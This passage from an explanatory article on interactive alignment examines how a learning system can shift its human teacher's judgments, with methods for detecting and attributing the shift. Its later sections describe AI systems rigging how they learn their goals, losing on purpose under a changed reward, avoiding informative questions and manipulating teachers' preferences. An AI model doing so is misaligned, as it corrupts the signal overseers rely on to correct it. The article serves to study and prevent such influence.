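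| Machine trained by someone else | Output from a learner that keeps changing in response to another teacher | That any changing AI would have had the same effect, even one that ignored this teacher's labels |

Suppose the toxicity boundary rises by 20 points among teachers who train their own learner, 19 among those whose learner trains on someone else's labels, 12 among those with a frozen learner, and 5 among those with no learner. The 5 points without a learner are natural shift. Seeing a learner's output adds 7 points, and seeing that output change adds another 7. The learner's response to the teacher's own labels adds only 1. In this invented case, retraining the learner less often might reduce the shift, but changing how closely it follows each teacher would make little difference.

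The developer can also use the group with someone else's machine to check whether people move towards the machine they were given, provided some of those machines learned from strict teachers and others from lenient ones. If people are assigned machines at random and the two sets of people move in opposite directions, that is strong evidence of an induced shift, because practice and tiredness can't explain the difference.

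*AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* (2026) shows why the group without a machine matters. Students took a test of concepts before and after playing an educational game. The median score rose by two points both in the two groups that had an AI character to help them and in the group that didn't. Without that last group, what students learned from the game would have looked like an effect of the AI. The researchers also moved some students between groups according to whether they had used the AI, which a developer should avoid because people who choose to use an AI may differ from those who don't.

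All groups need the same instructions, the same amount of work and the same anchors. It also helps to measure the learner and the teacher separately, because a single score for the pair can hide a difference between them. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025), people and an AI developed shared names for things they had each observed. Compared with a version in which each side learned independently, the AI's names clearly improved (p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the evidence for improvement on the human side was much weaker (p = 0.073).

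### Testing after the machine has gone

The final test has to take place without the machine, but *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may do worse after losing a tool simply because it was useful, just as most people calculate more slowly without a calculator. To show that using the tool changed them, the developer has to compare them with people who never had it.

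They also warn that overall accuracy can't show whether a teacher has become better at telling cases apart or has only moved their boundary. A teacher who starts calling more comments toxic will catch more of the toxic ones, even without understanding them any better. The developer should therefore count missed toxic comments and false alarms separately.

The later test shows whether the change lasts, but the comparison group can also change in the meantime. Suppose the trained teachers' boundary is 50 at the end of training and still 50 two months later, while the comparison group, which had no machine, goes from 40 to 46. The difference between the groups falls from 10 points to 4, which looks like recovery even though the trained teachers haven't moved back. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a study of AI conversations that corrected people's misconceptions about psychology, and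 found that part of the change in such a difference can come from the comparison group. A developer should report each group's results as well as the difference between them.

### The Duke study

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used an anchor item to check whether an AI system had really improved. Sixty-three researchers from six departments at Duke University each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper close to their field. They gave every idea an overall score out of 10 and scores for eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

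Zhang and colleagues then adjusted how the system scored ideas to match the faculty members' first ratings, and used it to choose six AI ideas for each person from the same pool of 100. The participants rated these a median of 23 days later, along with the published idea they had already seen. Nobody had told them that an idea would be repeated.

| | Change in average overall score | 95% confidence interval |
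|---|---|---|
| Unchanged published idea (the control) | +0.44 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
| AI ideas | +0.29 | |
| AI ideas, after subtracting each person's change on the control | −0.16 | −0.77 to 0.45 |

Scores for the AI ideas rose after the adjustment, but scores for an idea that hadn't changed rose even more. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the unchanged idea's rise, which left no gain. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which would make any improvement harder to see. Without those repeated ideas, the gain was 0.57 before the correction and 0.12 after it, and the corrected gain was not statistically significant.

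This demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about the scientists. The control's rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). Depending on how the researchers treated outliers, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48, with p-values from 0.036 to 0.226. The interval for the corrected gain is also wide enough to include a modest real improvement.

The ratings were noisy because each person had only one anchor. Test–retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score both times. The standard error of a single rating was 1.585 points, so the smallest change in one person that the researchers could confidently treat as real was

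1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points,

which is almost half the scale. An average over many people is more precise, but with this much scatter a study would need about 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 0.44. If errors on different items were independent, nine anchors per person would reduce the 4.4 points to about 1.5.

The study also had no group without exposure to AI. Another 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that familiarity with the survey didn't raise scores much, but six of the seven ideas were AI-generated. The study therefore can't show whether AI ideas changed anyone's standards.

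Subtracting the control's change assumes that any new leniency raises the ratings of AI ideas and published ideas equally, which may not be true. The participants rated the published ideas substantially higher, and reading a dozen weaker AI ideas could have made a good published one look even better. That would raise the ratings of the published ideas but not those of the AI ideas, so the subtraction would remove a real gain. Using several anchors, some of them AI-generated, would help a developer check this.

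Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight qualities contributed to the overall scores, and found no significant change in any of these weights. If the scientists did change, they probably became slightly more generous but kept the same idea of what makes research good. For a future study, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving some people ideas chosen to match their earlier ratings and others ideas that go against them.

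### Telling a changed learner from a changed teacher

A developer who sees approval fall halfway through training needs to know whether the learner got worse or the teacher got stricter. *Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, gives a procedure for answering the same question about AI judges. Companies often use one AI model to score another's answers, and the provider of the judging model may update it without notice, so a drop in scores can mean either a worse product or a stricter judge.

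Li's solution is a set of anchor answers with fixed human scores. After every few ordinary answers, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor. With all scores between 0 and 1, the gap between judge and human is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2,

so g is 0.5 when they agree and lower when the judge is harsher. Let q be the average of g for the original judge. The test works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a stake of 1, and each anchor changes it:

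stake ← stake × [1 + λ(q − g)],

where λ, the size of the bet, may depend only on earlier results. Suppose q is 0.5, λ is 1, and the judge gives 0.4 to an anchor that people scored 0.6. Then g is 0.4 and the stake grows by 10%. After 49 such results in a row, it passes 100. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake has an expected value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five qualities to score and two directions for each, there are ten stakes, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the developer checks. Checking repeatedly with an ordinary significance test, by contrast, produces many false alarms. In Li's experiments, such a test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

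A separate test checks the product's scores for a drop. The decision rule combines the two alarms and here uses a waiting period of 300 items.

| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | Before the product alarm, or up to 300 items after it | The judge changed |
| Yes | Never, or more than 300 items after the product alarm | The product changed |

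The rule needs a waiting period because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores and may set off the product alarm first. If both the product and the judge have changed, the usual result is a finding that the judge changed, and the developer has to address that change before trusting any conclusion about the product.

Li tested the rule by telling a judge to score more strictly. In half the runs, the product got worse at the same time. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five ordinary items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. With a waiting period of 50 items, it did so in 91. On a second dataset, with the longer wait, it was right every time. But too few anchors can make the method misleading. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to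 the product in 48 of 60 runs.

To use this for interactive alignment, a developer would substitute the teacher for the judge, the learner for the product, and the teacher's original labels for the human scores. An AI judge can score an anchor with no record of its previous answer, but a teacher may remember calling a comment toxic and do so again to be consistent, even while judging new comments by a new standard. The anchors would then show no change, and a developer following the rule would wrongly conclude that the learner had changed. Two hundred anchors are harder to remember than one, but the teacher would see the same ones repeatedly over months of training.

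Li's method also assumes that a change in the product can't affect the judge, but in interactive alignment the learner's output may have changed the teacher. The anchor alarm can show that the teacher moved, but the developer still needs the comparison groups to find out why. The original labels also become outdated if the right standard changes, for example because a harmless phrase has become an insult. Li recommends collecting new labels for the anchors from time to time.

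### Dividing the credit for a rise in agreement

When both sides have moved, a developer can estimate each one's contribution by combining old and new versions of the teacher and the learner. The old learner is a saved copy. The old teacher is the set of labels recorded before the first contact, on items that the learner never trained on. Suppose agreement in the four combinations is as follows:

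| | Old teacher | New teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Old learner | 60% | 70% |
| New learner | 75% | 90% |

Agreement rose by 30 points in total. If we change the learner first, it adds 15 points (from 60 to 75), and the teacher then adds 15 more (from 75 to 90). If we change the teacher first, the teacher adds 10 points (from 60 to 70) and the learner adds 20 (from 70 to 90). Neither order is more correct, so we average them:

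learner: (15 + 20) / 2 = 17.5 points

teacher: (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5 points

About 42% of the rise therefore came from the teacher. Game theorists call this way of sharing credit the Shapley value. The two orders give different answers because changing both sides adds 5 points more than the sum of the two separate effects, and averaging splits those 5 points equally between the sides. A developer should also report the range, which for the teacher is 10 to 15 points. In the original toxicity example, where both sides ended at 60, the two orders agree and give the teacher 20 of the 30 points.

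The teacher's 12.5 points reflect every cause of movement, including natural shift. To estimate how much the machine caused, the developer can repeat the calculation with the old and new labels from the group that worked without a machine. If that group's movement would have added 4 points, the machine may have caused about 8.5 of the teacher's 12.5.

The calculation is straightforward when the learner classifies a fixed set of comments, because the new learner can label the same comments that the teacher judged at the start. It is harder with a chatbot, because the teacher's early judgments don't cover the new version's answers. A held-out panel can judge those answers instead if its members' baseline labels were similar to the teacher's. A preference model fitted only to the teacher's early labels can also judge them, but its predictions become less reliable as the new answers differ more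 from the old ones.

Few studies have the data to show whether the teacher changed and why. Most of the works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review that recorded any adaptation recorded it only in people (12) or only in AI (8).

### Whether the teacher moved towards the machine

A teacher can change a lot without coming much closer to the learner. Suppose two numbers describe what a teacher values in an answer, such as the weight they give to brevity and the weight they give to politeness. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and ends at (3, 4), and the machine began at (10, 0). The teacher has moved a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. To find how much of this was towards the machine, we use

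movement towards the machine = (T₁ − T₀) · (L₀ − T₀) / |L₀ − T₀|,

where T₀ and T₁ are the teacher's old and new positions and L₀ is the machine's starting position. Here that gives (3 × 10 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 3. The teacher moved 3 units towards the machine's position and 4 units in a direction unrelated to it. Because of the sideways movement, the distance between them fell only from 10 to about 8.1.

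The formula uses the machine's starting position because the machine moves too. If the machine moved to (3, 4) to match the teacher, measuring against its final position would make the teacher appear to have moved straight towards it.

A developer can estimate these positions the way Zhang and colleagues estimated the scientists' weights, by checking how strongly each quality predicts the overall rating. Their system initially gave a quarter of the total weight to how far an idea departs from established ways of thinking. The scientists' overall scores hardly depended on this quality, and that didn't change significantly in the second round. So there was no sign that the scientists were adopting the system's original priorities, though they had seen only the ideas it chose, not its weights.

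Some movement towards any point will happen by chance, so the figure of 3 becomes meaningful when the developer compares it with the average for people who worked without the machine.

### Testing concepts through similarity

Labels can stay the same while the concept behind them changes. A teacher who once called a comment toxic because of its wording may still call it toxic, but now because of its intent. To find such changes, a developer can ask the teacher which comments seem alike, without mentioning toxicity.

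In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) had students rate how alike pairs of skin lesions looked, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students then learned to recognise ten types of lesion over 500 trials and rated the same pairs again. Among the 31 students in the analysis, accuracy on new images rose from 17% to 73%. The average similarity rating rose from 5.57 to 6.23 for lesions of the same type and fell from 4.24 to 3.97 for lesions of different types.

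People might give such ratings because they remember that two items share a name. Jacoby and Kellman checked this using types with similar names, such as basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Similarity fell by about as much for these pairs (0.25) as for the others (0.27), so the names probably didn't drive the ratings. *Category bias in similarity ratings* (Ashby, Chaloupka and Zeithamova, 2023) tested the same idea with 209 people who learned to sort faces into three families. People came to see members of a family as more alike when they shared facial features, but sharing a surname had no such effect when the families were arbitrary.

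Jacoby and Kellman's study had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from seeing the images again. *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* compared people who learned the categories with people who had the same training but failed to learn them. The learners came to rate items from different categories as more different. That makes exposure alone a less likely explanation, although the learners may have differed from the others before training.

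Rating scales bring back the problem of leniency, which an odd-one-out test avoids. The person sees three items and picks the one that least belongs, so, as *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out, nobody has to interpret a scale. Take these three comments:

- A quotes a slur in order to condemn it.
- B uses the same slur as an insult.
- C condemns racism without quoting anyone.

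When A resembles B in wording and C in intent, a teacher who groups them by wording picks C as the odd one out, and one who groups them by intent picks B. If a teacher's choice changes from C to B during training, and similar choices change in the same way, their concept has probably moved from wording to intent.

The learner can take the same test. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes the usual calculation for images. A neural network represents each item as a list of numbers, and the similarity of two items is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. If a network represents A as (0.9, 0.4), B as (1, 0) and C as (0, 1), the similarity is 0.9 for A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. A and B are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is C. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) used a related test on words, in which people and language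 models chose which of two terms was closer to a third.

To see whether a teacher has moved towards the learner, the developer can look at the triplets on which they initially disagreed. A teacher who changes an answer has two other options, one of which is the learner's choice. If the teacher changes 20 answers at random, about ten should match the learner's. If 16 do, the learner may have influenced the teacher, and the developer can check whether the group without a machine shows the same pattern.

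These tests can require a lot of judgements. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* covers 1,854 objects, which form 1.06 billion possible triplets, though the researchers had found that 1.46 million judgements were enough to predict most of what could be predicted. A set of 12 anchor comments has only 220 triplets, which one teacher could work through in a few sessions. Because people differ from one another, even the best possible model could predict only about 67% of human choices about the THINGS images.

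It is also possible to put one number on the whole shift. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compares the similarities between all pairs of items before and after researchers fit a model to human choices:

shift = 1 − correlation between the old and new similarities.

A shift of 0 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged. The same formula works for a teacher's ratings, but inconsistent ratings also lower the correlation, so the teacher's shift needs to be larger than that of people who worked without the machine. The study also found that models with quite different patterns became very similar after the fitting.

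That is a reason for caution when a teacher and a learner give matching answers on such a test. Rane and colleagues treat similarity as evidence of shared concepts, but not as proof. They mention an image classifier that had learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. On triplets in which every wolf stood in snow, it could make the same choices as a person looking at the animals. To find out whether a learner was using the snow or the animal, a developer would have to include a wolf on grass and a dog in snow.

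## Judging whether a change in the teacher is acceptable

A developer who finds that the learner changed the teacher still has to decide whether the change was bad. People's judgments sometimes move closer to a machine's because the machine is right. The clearest examples come from Go and chess, where winning doesn't depend on the opinion of the player or the program.

### When moving towards the machine was an improvement

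In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Other programs stronger than any human followed over the next year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. It uses the program KataGo to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of human moves changed little from 1950 until AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

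Human players' moves have also matched the choices of such programs much more often since 2017, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

Copying doesn't explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too, as did moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence in the data, so players couldn't simply have memorised what to do. Players also tried new moves earlier in the game. Before the programs, the first move that made a game differ from all earlier ones scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, and afterwards it scored 0.09 points lower.

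A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't rule out other causes of improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also reports that the overall gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more.

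KataGo was the judge, so players could score better just by playing more like a program. This objection is less serious because a program's strength can be measured. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

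*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people a machine's chess concepts directly. AlphaZero learned chess without human games. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that separated the plans it chose from worse plans it had considered. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

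Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

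In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen later, a plan that loses without that weakness.

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the group was tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the specific concepts, and the study had no comparison group to help rule this out.

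In this study, an answer was correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose, so the rise from 25% to 47% is a rise in agreement with a machine, which is also what a labelling project measures. We can treat it as likely evidence of learning because AlphaZero's moves win games. If four content moderators became equally good at predicting an AI's toxicity labels, we would know only that they had learned how the AI assigns those labels.

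### Is human adaptation part of the goal?

Toxicity has no equivalent of a won game, so a developer needs another way to judge a change in the teacher. Some researchers argue that people and AI should adapt to each other. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and proposes a framework with two halves, "Aligning AI to Humans" and "Aligning Humans to AI". The second half means helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) also calls for people to engage critically with AI systems as the two evolve together.

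A teacher who gets better at spotting the learner's mistakes has adapted in the way Shen and colleagues intend. They aren't asking people to agree with machines. But a teacher whose toxicity boundary moves from 40 to 60 has also adapted, and the definition doesn't help a developer decide whether that change is good. Shen and colleagues argue that AI should follow people's values rather than their preferences, partly because preferences adapt to circumstances. This helps if the teacher's preferences change while their values stay the same, but values can change too.

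Li and Song argue that mutual adaptation also works better. In their navigation experiment, one partner sees a whole map, the other sees only the squares around its own position, and they exchange short messages to reach a goal. The success rate was higher with mutual adaptation, but this is weak evidence that people should adapt, because a neural network played the human in this task. The version with mutual adaptation also had extra components, including one that gave guidance, so we can't attribute the difference to the "human" adapting. Another reason for caution is that when Li and Song tested variants of their system, the best succeeded only 15.6% of the time, far below the 85.5% in their main result.

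Their method does include a limit on how far the human side may change. If D is the distance between the human's current and original behaviour, and τ is the permitted distance, the system pays a penalty of

λ × max(0, D − τ),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Changes within the limit cost nothing. But the limit treats all changes of the same size alike, so a teacher who learns to recognise coded insults uses up as much of it as one who is worn down into tolerating open ones. Li and Song acknowledge that a technical limit can't settle how much influence is appropriate.

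Long and Chilton give a test for some of these changes. They count human adaptation as an improvement only if people's expectations of a system and reliance on it come to match what it can do. For example, after several successful bookings, a traveller may start checking an agent's summary instead of the full itinerary. To judge whether this is sensible, a developer can count how often the agent's summaries leave out something important.

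Chen and colleagues also look beyond people's immediate approval, because an answer people like may lead them to rely too heavily on the system. They would judge a coding assistant by whether it and the programmer together produce correct, maintainable code, with proper human oversight.

Both approaches work when the teacher's new view can be checked against facts. For example, a teacher may come to believe that the learner can recognise sarcasm, which a developer can test. But no test of the learner's abilities can establish whether an insult aimed at a politician should count as toxic.

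### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, since people partly construct their preferences through interaction. They therefore propose rules for the influence. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. A system should try to improve a person's well-being while meeting five conditions:

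- Inner coherence: it keeps conflict between these layers within a limit. For example, it shouldn't feed a short-term want that undermines a long-term commitment.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person looks back on what happened and broadly approves.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline, such as little or no intervention.
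- Epistemic integrity: the system doesn't make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Bounded influence is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a developer measures the average toxicity boundary each week for teachers working with the learner and for a comparison group working without it.

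| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the learner | 43 | 50 | 56 | 60 |
| Without the learner | 41 | 42 | 44 | 45 |
| Gap | 2 | 8 | 12 | 15 |

Kanwal and Tran set one limit for the sum of the gaps and another for the gap at any one time. If these limits are 40 and 10, the teachers meet the first, with a total of 37, but break the second in week 3. The second limit is supposed to prevent sudden changes, but a gap that jumped to 9 in the first week and stayed there would meet both limits. To control the speed of change, a developer would need to limit how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

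Reflective endorsement has a different weakness, which is that teachers judge the change after the system has influenced them, so a thoroughly persuaded teacher will approve. The other conditions might rule out such a change, but epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements.

Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the framework, and they leave developers to choose the limits and the baseline. They also accept that staying close to the baseline can be wrong. For example, if a teacher initially overlooks insults against one ethnic group, we should want that teacher to change.

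### Which version of the person should count?

Carroll and colleagues explain why this choice is difficult. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving would be best by the standards of every possible version of the person. Their main example is Bob, whose opinion of conspiracy videos reverses after he watches them.

The toxicity example is ambiguous too. The original teacher wants the learner to use a boundary of 40, while the later teacher wants 60. But they disagree only about comments that score between 40 and 60, so a developer can still trust either set of labels for all other comments.

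Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could have when preferences change.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Influence it can reward | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changes that make the person easier to please later | Later gains can outweigh the original person's objections |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Any change that makes the person look back favourably | It ignores what the person wanted before |
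| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeping the person as they were, or changing them to reach their original goals | It can lock in early views or leave the person unhappy |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Changes those preferences favour | Natural change can be bad, and the system can't help the person improve on it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, as long as they change only as they would have naturally | None | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
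| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Influence with an immediate payoff, such as clickbait | It misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developer considers correct | Any change that serves that version's goals | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version that could come about | Only influence that every version finds at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

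If a developer trains the learner using only the teacher's original labels, which is close to initial reward, the learner gains nothing by changing the teacher's mind. But suppose the teacher later discovers that a harmless-looking phrase is a coded insult. Flagging the phrase will still count as an error under the original labels, so the developer will train the learner to stop flagging it.

Carroll and colleagues call the more general problem lock-in. They imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him one, and to win him back if he loses interest. Asking him about his preferences again from time to time won't necessarily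 help, because the system may have kept him in a state where he gives the same answer.

Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he then finds that he hates it. To serve his original preferences, the assistant should still keep encouraging him.

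Using only the teacher's final judgement has the opposite problem. A learner scores 100% against the final labels whether it learned the teacher's original boundary or persuaded the teacher to accept its own. If persuading the teacher takes less training than learning from them, the developer will end up rewarding manipulation.

ParetoUD tries to avoid choosing between versions of a person. It allows a system to influence someone only if every possible version of that person thinks the result is at least as good as inaction. Among the options that qualify, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. Explaining the coded insult to the teacher would probably qualify, since the teacher would want to know what the phrase means, both before and after learning it, but persuading the teacher to move from 40 to 60 would not.

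In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real life. Carroll and colleagues agree that the rule is very cautious, but suggest that if nothing else qualifies, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. They doubt that any objective can give a definitive answer, and point out that people often help one another acceptably without such a theory.

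### Four tests for a changed label

A developer can likewise make a reasonable judgement without a complete theory. Suppose a teacher at first labels all personal insults toxic. After six weeks with a learner, the teacher accepts insults aimed at politicians but still rejects the same insults when they target private citizens. The learner probably caused the shift, because it accepted insults aimed at politicians from the start and teachers without a learner haven't changed. Four tests can help the developer decide whether to accept the shift.

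The developer can ask whether the teacher approves of the change both before and after it happens. Before training, the developer asks, for example, how the teacher would feel about coming to accept insults aimed at politicians. At the end, the developer shows the teacher their old and new labels and asks which they prefer. Approval at both times is better evidence than approval at the end alone, because the teacher gives the first answer before the learner has had any influence on them.

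A teacher who is asked in advance may reject a good change because they haven't yet seen the cases that would convince them. Many Go players in 2015 would probably have rejected moves that they later played, though they would have welcomed any change that helped them win more often. It may therefore be better to ask teachers which ways of changing their minds they would accept, such as seeing new cases or learning new facts, than whether they would accept a particular result. Asking in advance can also let through a bad change if the teacher already trusts the machine too much and would adopt whatever it suggests.

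A second test is whether the teacher can give a reason and apply it consistently. This teacher might say that people need to be free to criticise those in power. The developer can then show them an insult aimed at a politician's ten-year-old child. If the reason is guiding their labels, they should label the insult toxic. If they label it acceptable, they may just have got used to insults in political comments.

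People can invent reasons for a change afterwards, though, and a chatbot can supply good ones. A teacher may also have learned something valuable that they can't explain. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters examples without describing the concepts, and warned that even their own descriptions might not fully capture the concepts. A developer who had required the grandmasters to explain what they learned might have dismissed real progress.

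The change should also be reversible. To test this, the teacher could spend a few weeks away from the learner, then read the best arguments for the old rule and examples of politicians who left office because of abuse. A teacher who can still apply the old rule, and would return to it for a good enough reason, has kept some independence.

This test also rules out some acceptable changes and allows some unacceptable ones. Someone who has learned what a coded insult means can't easily go back to reading it innocently, and there is no reason to want them to. Bob returns to his original views as soon as the videos stop, but that doesn't make it acceptable to show them to him. A temporary change can also do lasting damage if the developer has already trained the learner on the labels Bob gave while it lasted.

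Finally, the developer can check whether the change in the teacher raised the machine's agreement with the teacher. If insults aimed at politicians make up 8% of the comments, the teacher's new view of them raises agreement by 8 percentage points without any improvement in the machine. The developer then has good reason to look more closely, because training could have favoured whatever moved the teacher toward this view.

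A learner also gains when it is right and the teacher comes to see it, as with the coded insult, so a gain doesn't prove manipulation. A change can also be harmful when the learner doesn't gain. For example, a teacher who gets tired and labels comments at random lowers agreement, but their labels are worse than before. Comparing teachers randomly assigned to strict and lenient learners is more informative than checking whether the learner gained. If each group moves towards its own learner's view and is equally sure of its reasons, both may be adopting whatever view their learner started with.

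Sometimes the teacher isn't the one who decides whether a change is acceptable. A contractor who labels comments under a website's written policy might pass all four tests and still depart from it. The developer should then take the contractor's reasons to whoever is responsible for the policy, who can change the rule for everyone if they agree. Otherwise the old rule still applies, even if the contractor sincerely disagrees with it.

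## Protecting the teaching signal

By the time a developer rejects a change in the teacher, the learner may already have trained on the changed labels. A developer can try to prevent such changes by altering what the learner gains from changing people, or by altering how people work with the learner. The first approach has a well-developed theory but little testing outside simulations, while the second relies mostly on common sense.

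### Reward learning that the learner can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what people want while already acting on what they have learned. Such a system can sometimes choose its own goal by choosing how to learn about it.

Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. Aiming to be a banker earns 10 points and aiming to be a doctor earns 1, because becoming a banker is easier. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother guarantees the easier goal, and the child learns nothing from her answer.

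Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if nothing the system does can change the goal it should expect to end up with, on average. They call it uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the system can discover but can't alter. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a possible goal, h is everything the system has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The system's actions can reveal which world it is in, but they can't change which goal is right in that world.

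| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Either answer from each parent, independently and with equal chances | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The same answer from both, with equal chances of either | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

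In the second row, the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career.

A chess example shows why making the process unriggable isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, the program can change the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that a white win earns the point is 50% under either rule, so the process is unriggable. The program will still change the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

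With a riggable process, a system may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point. Whichever career is right, asking the father is then one point better, but the child still asks the mother, because it counts 9 points (10 − 1) for asking her and only 1 for asking him. A system may also choose not to learn. In one simulation, a program that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking them. It treated the two careers as equally likely and went for the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 points by its own count and −0.1 by the correct goal.

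A learner could do much the same if it chose which comments to send to which teachers. It might send borderline comments to a lenient teacher, or never ask about comments it expected the teacher to call toxic. A developer can prevent this by choosing the comments and assigning them to teachers at random. But if the learner's outputs can move a teacher from 40 to 60, the process is riggable even with one teacher and a fixed set of comments.

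Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable if the system aims at what it would have learned under some fixed way of behaving. In their example, a system that must follow whatever goal an envelope contains in an hour can write its own goal and put it inside. The system gains nothing by tampering if it must instead follow the goal the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on.

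For a teacher, the equivalent target is the labels they would have given if they had never encountered the learner. For old comments, the developer can use the labels the teacher gave before first encountering it. For new comments, the developer has to predict those labels, perhaps from the labels of people who worked without the learner.

The method also conflicts with one purpose of interactive alignment, letting people correct a system as they go. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The designer therefore has to settle a great deal in advance, and a designer who could do that would have less need for a teacher.

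### Leaving out the gain from changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove one way for an agent to score well on its goal, rather than trying to fix the goal in advance. Their method gives the agent no credit for gains it makes by influencing parts of the world they call delicate, where the right state is hard to specify and deliberate harm is easy. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

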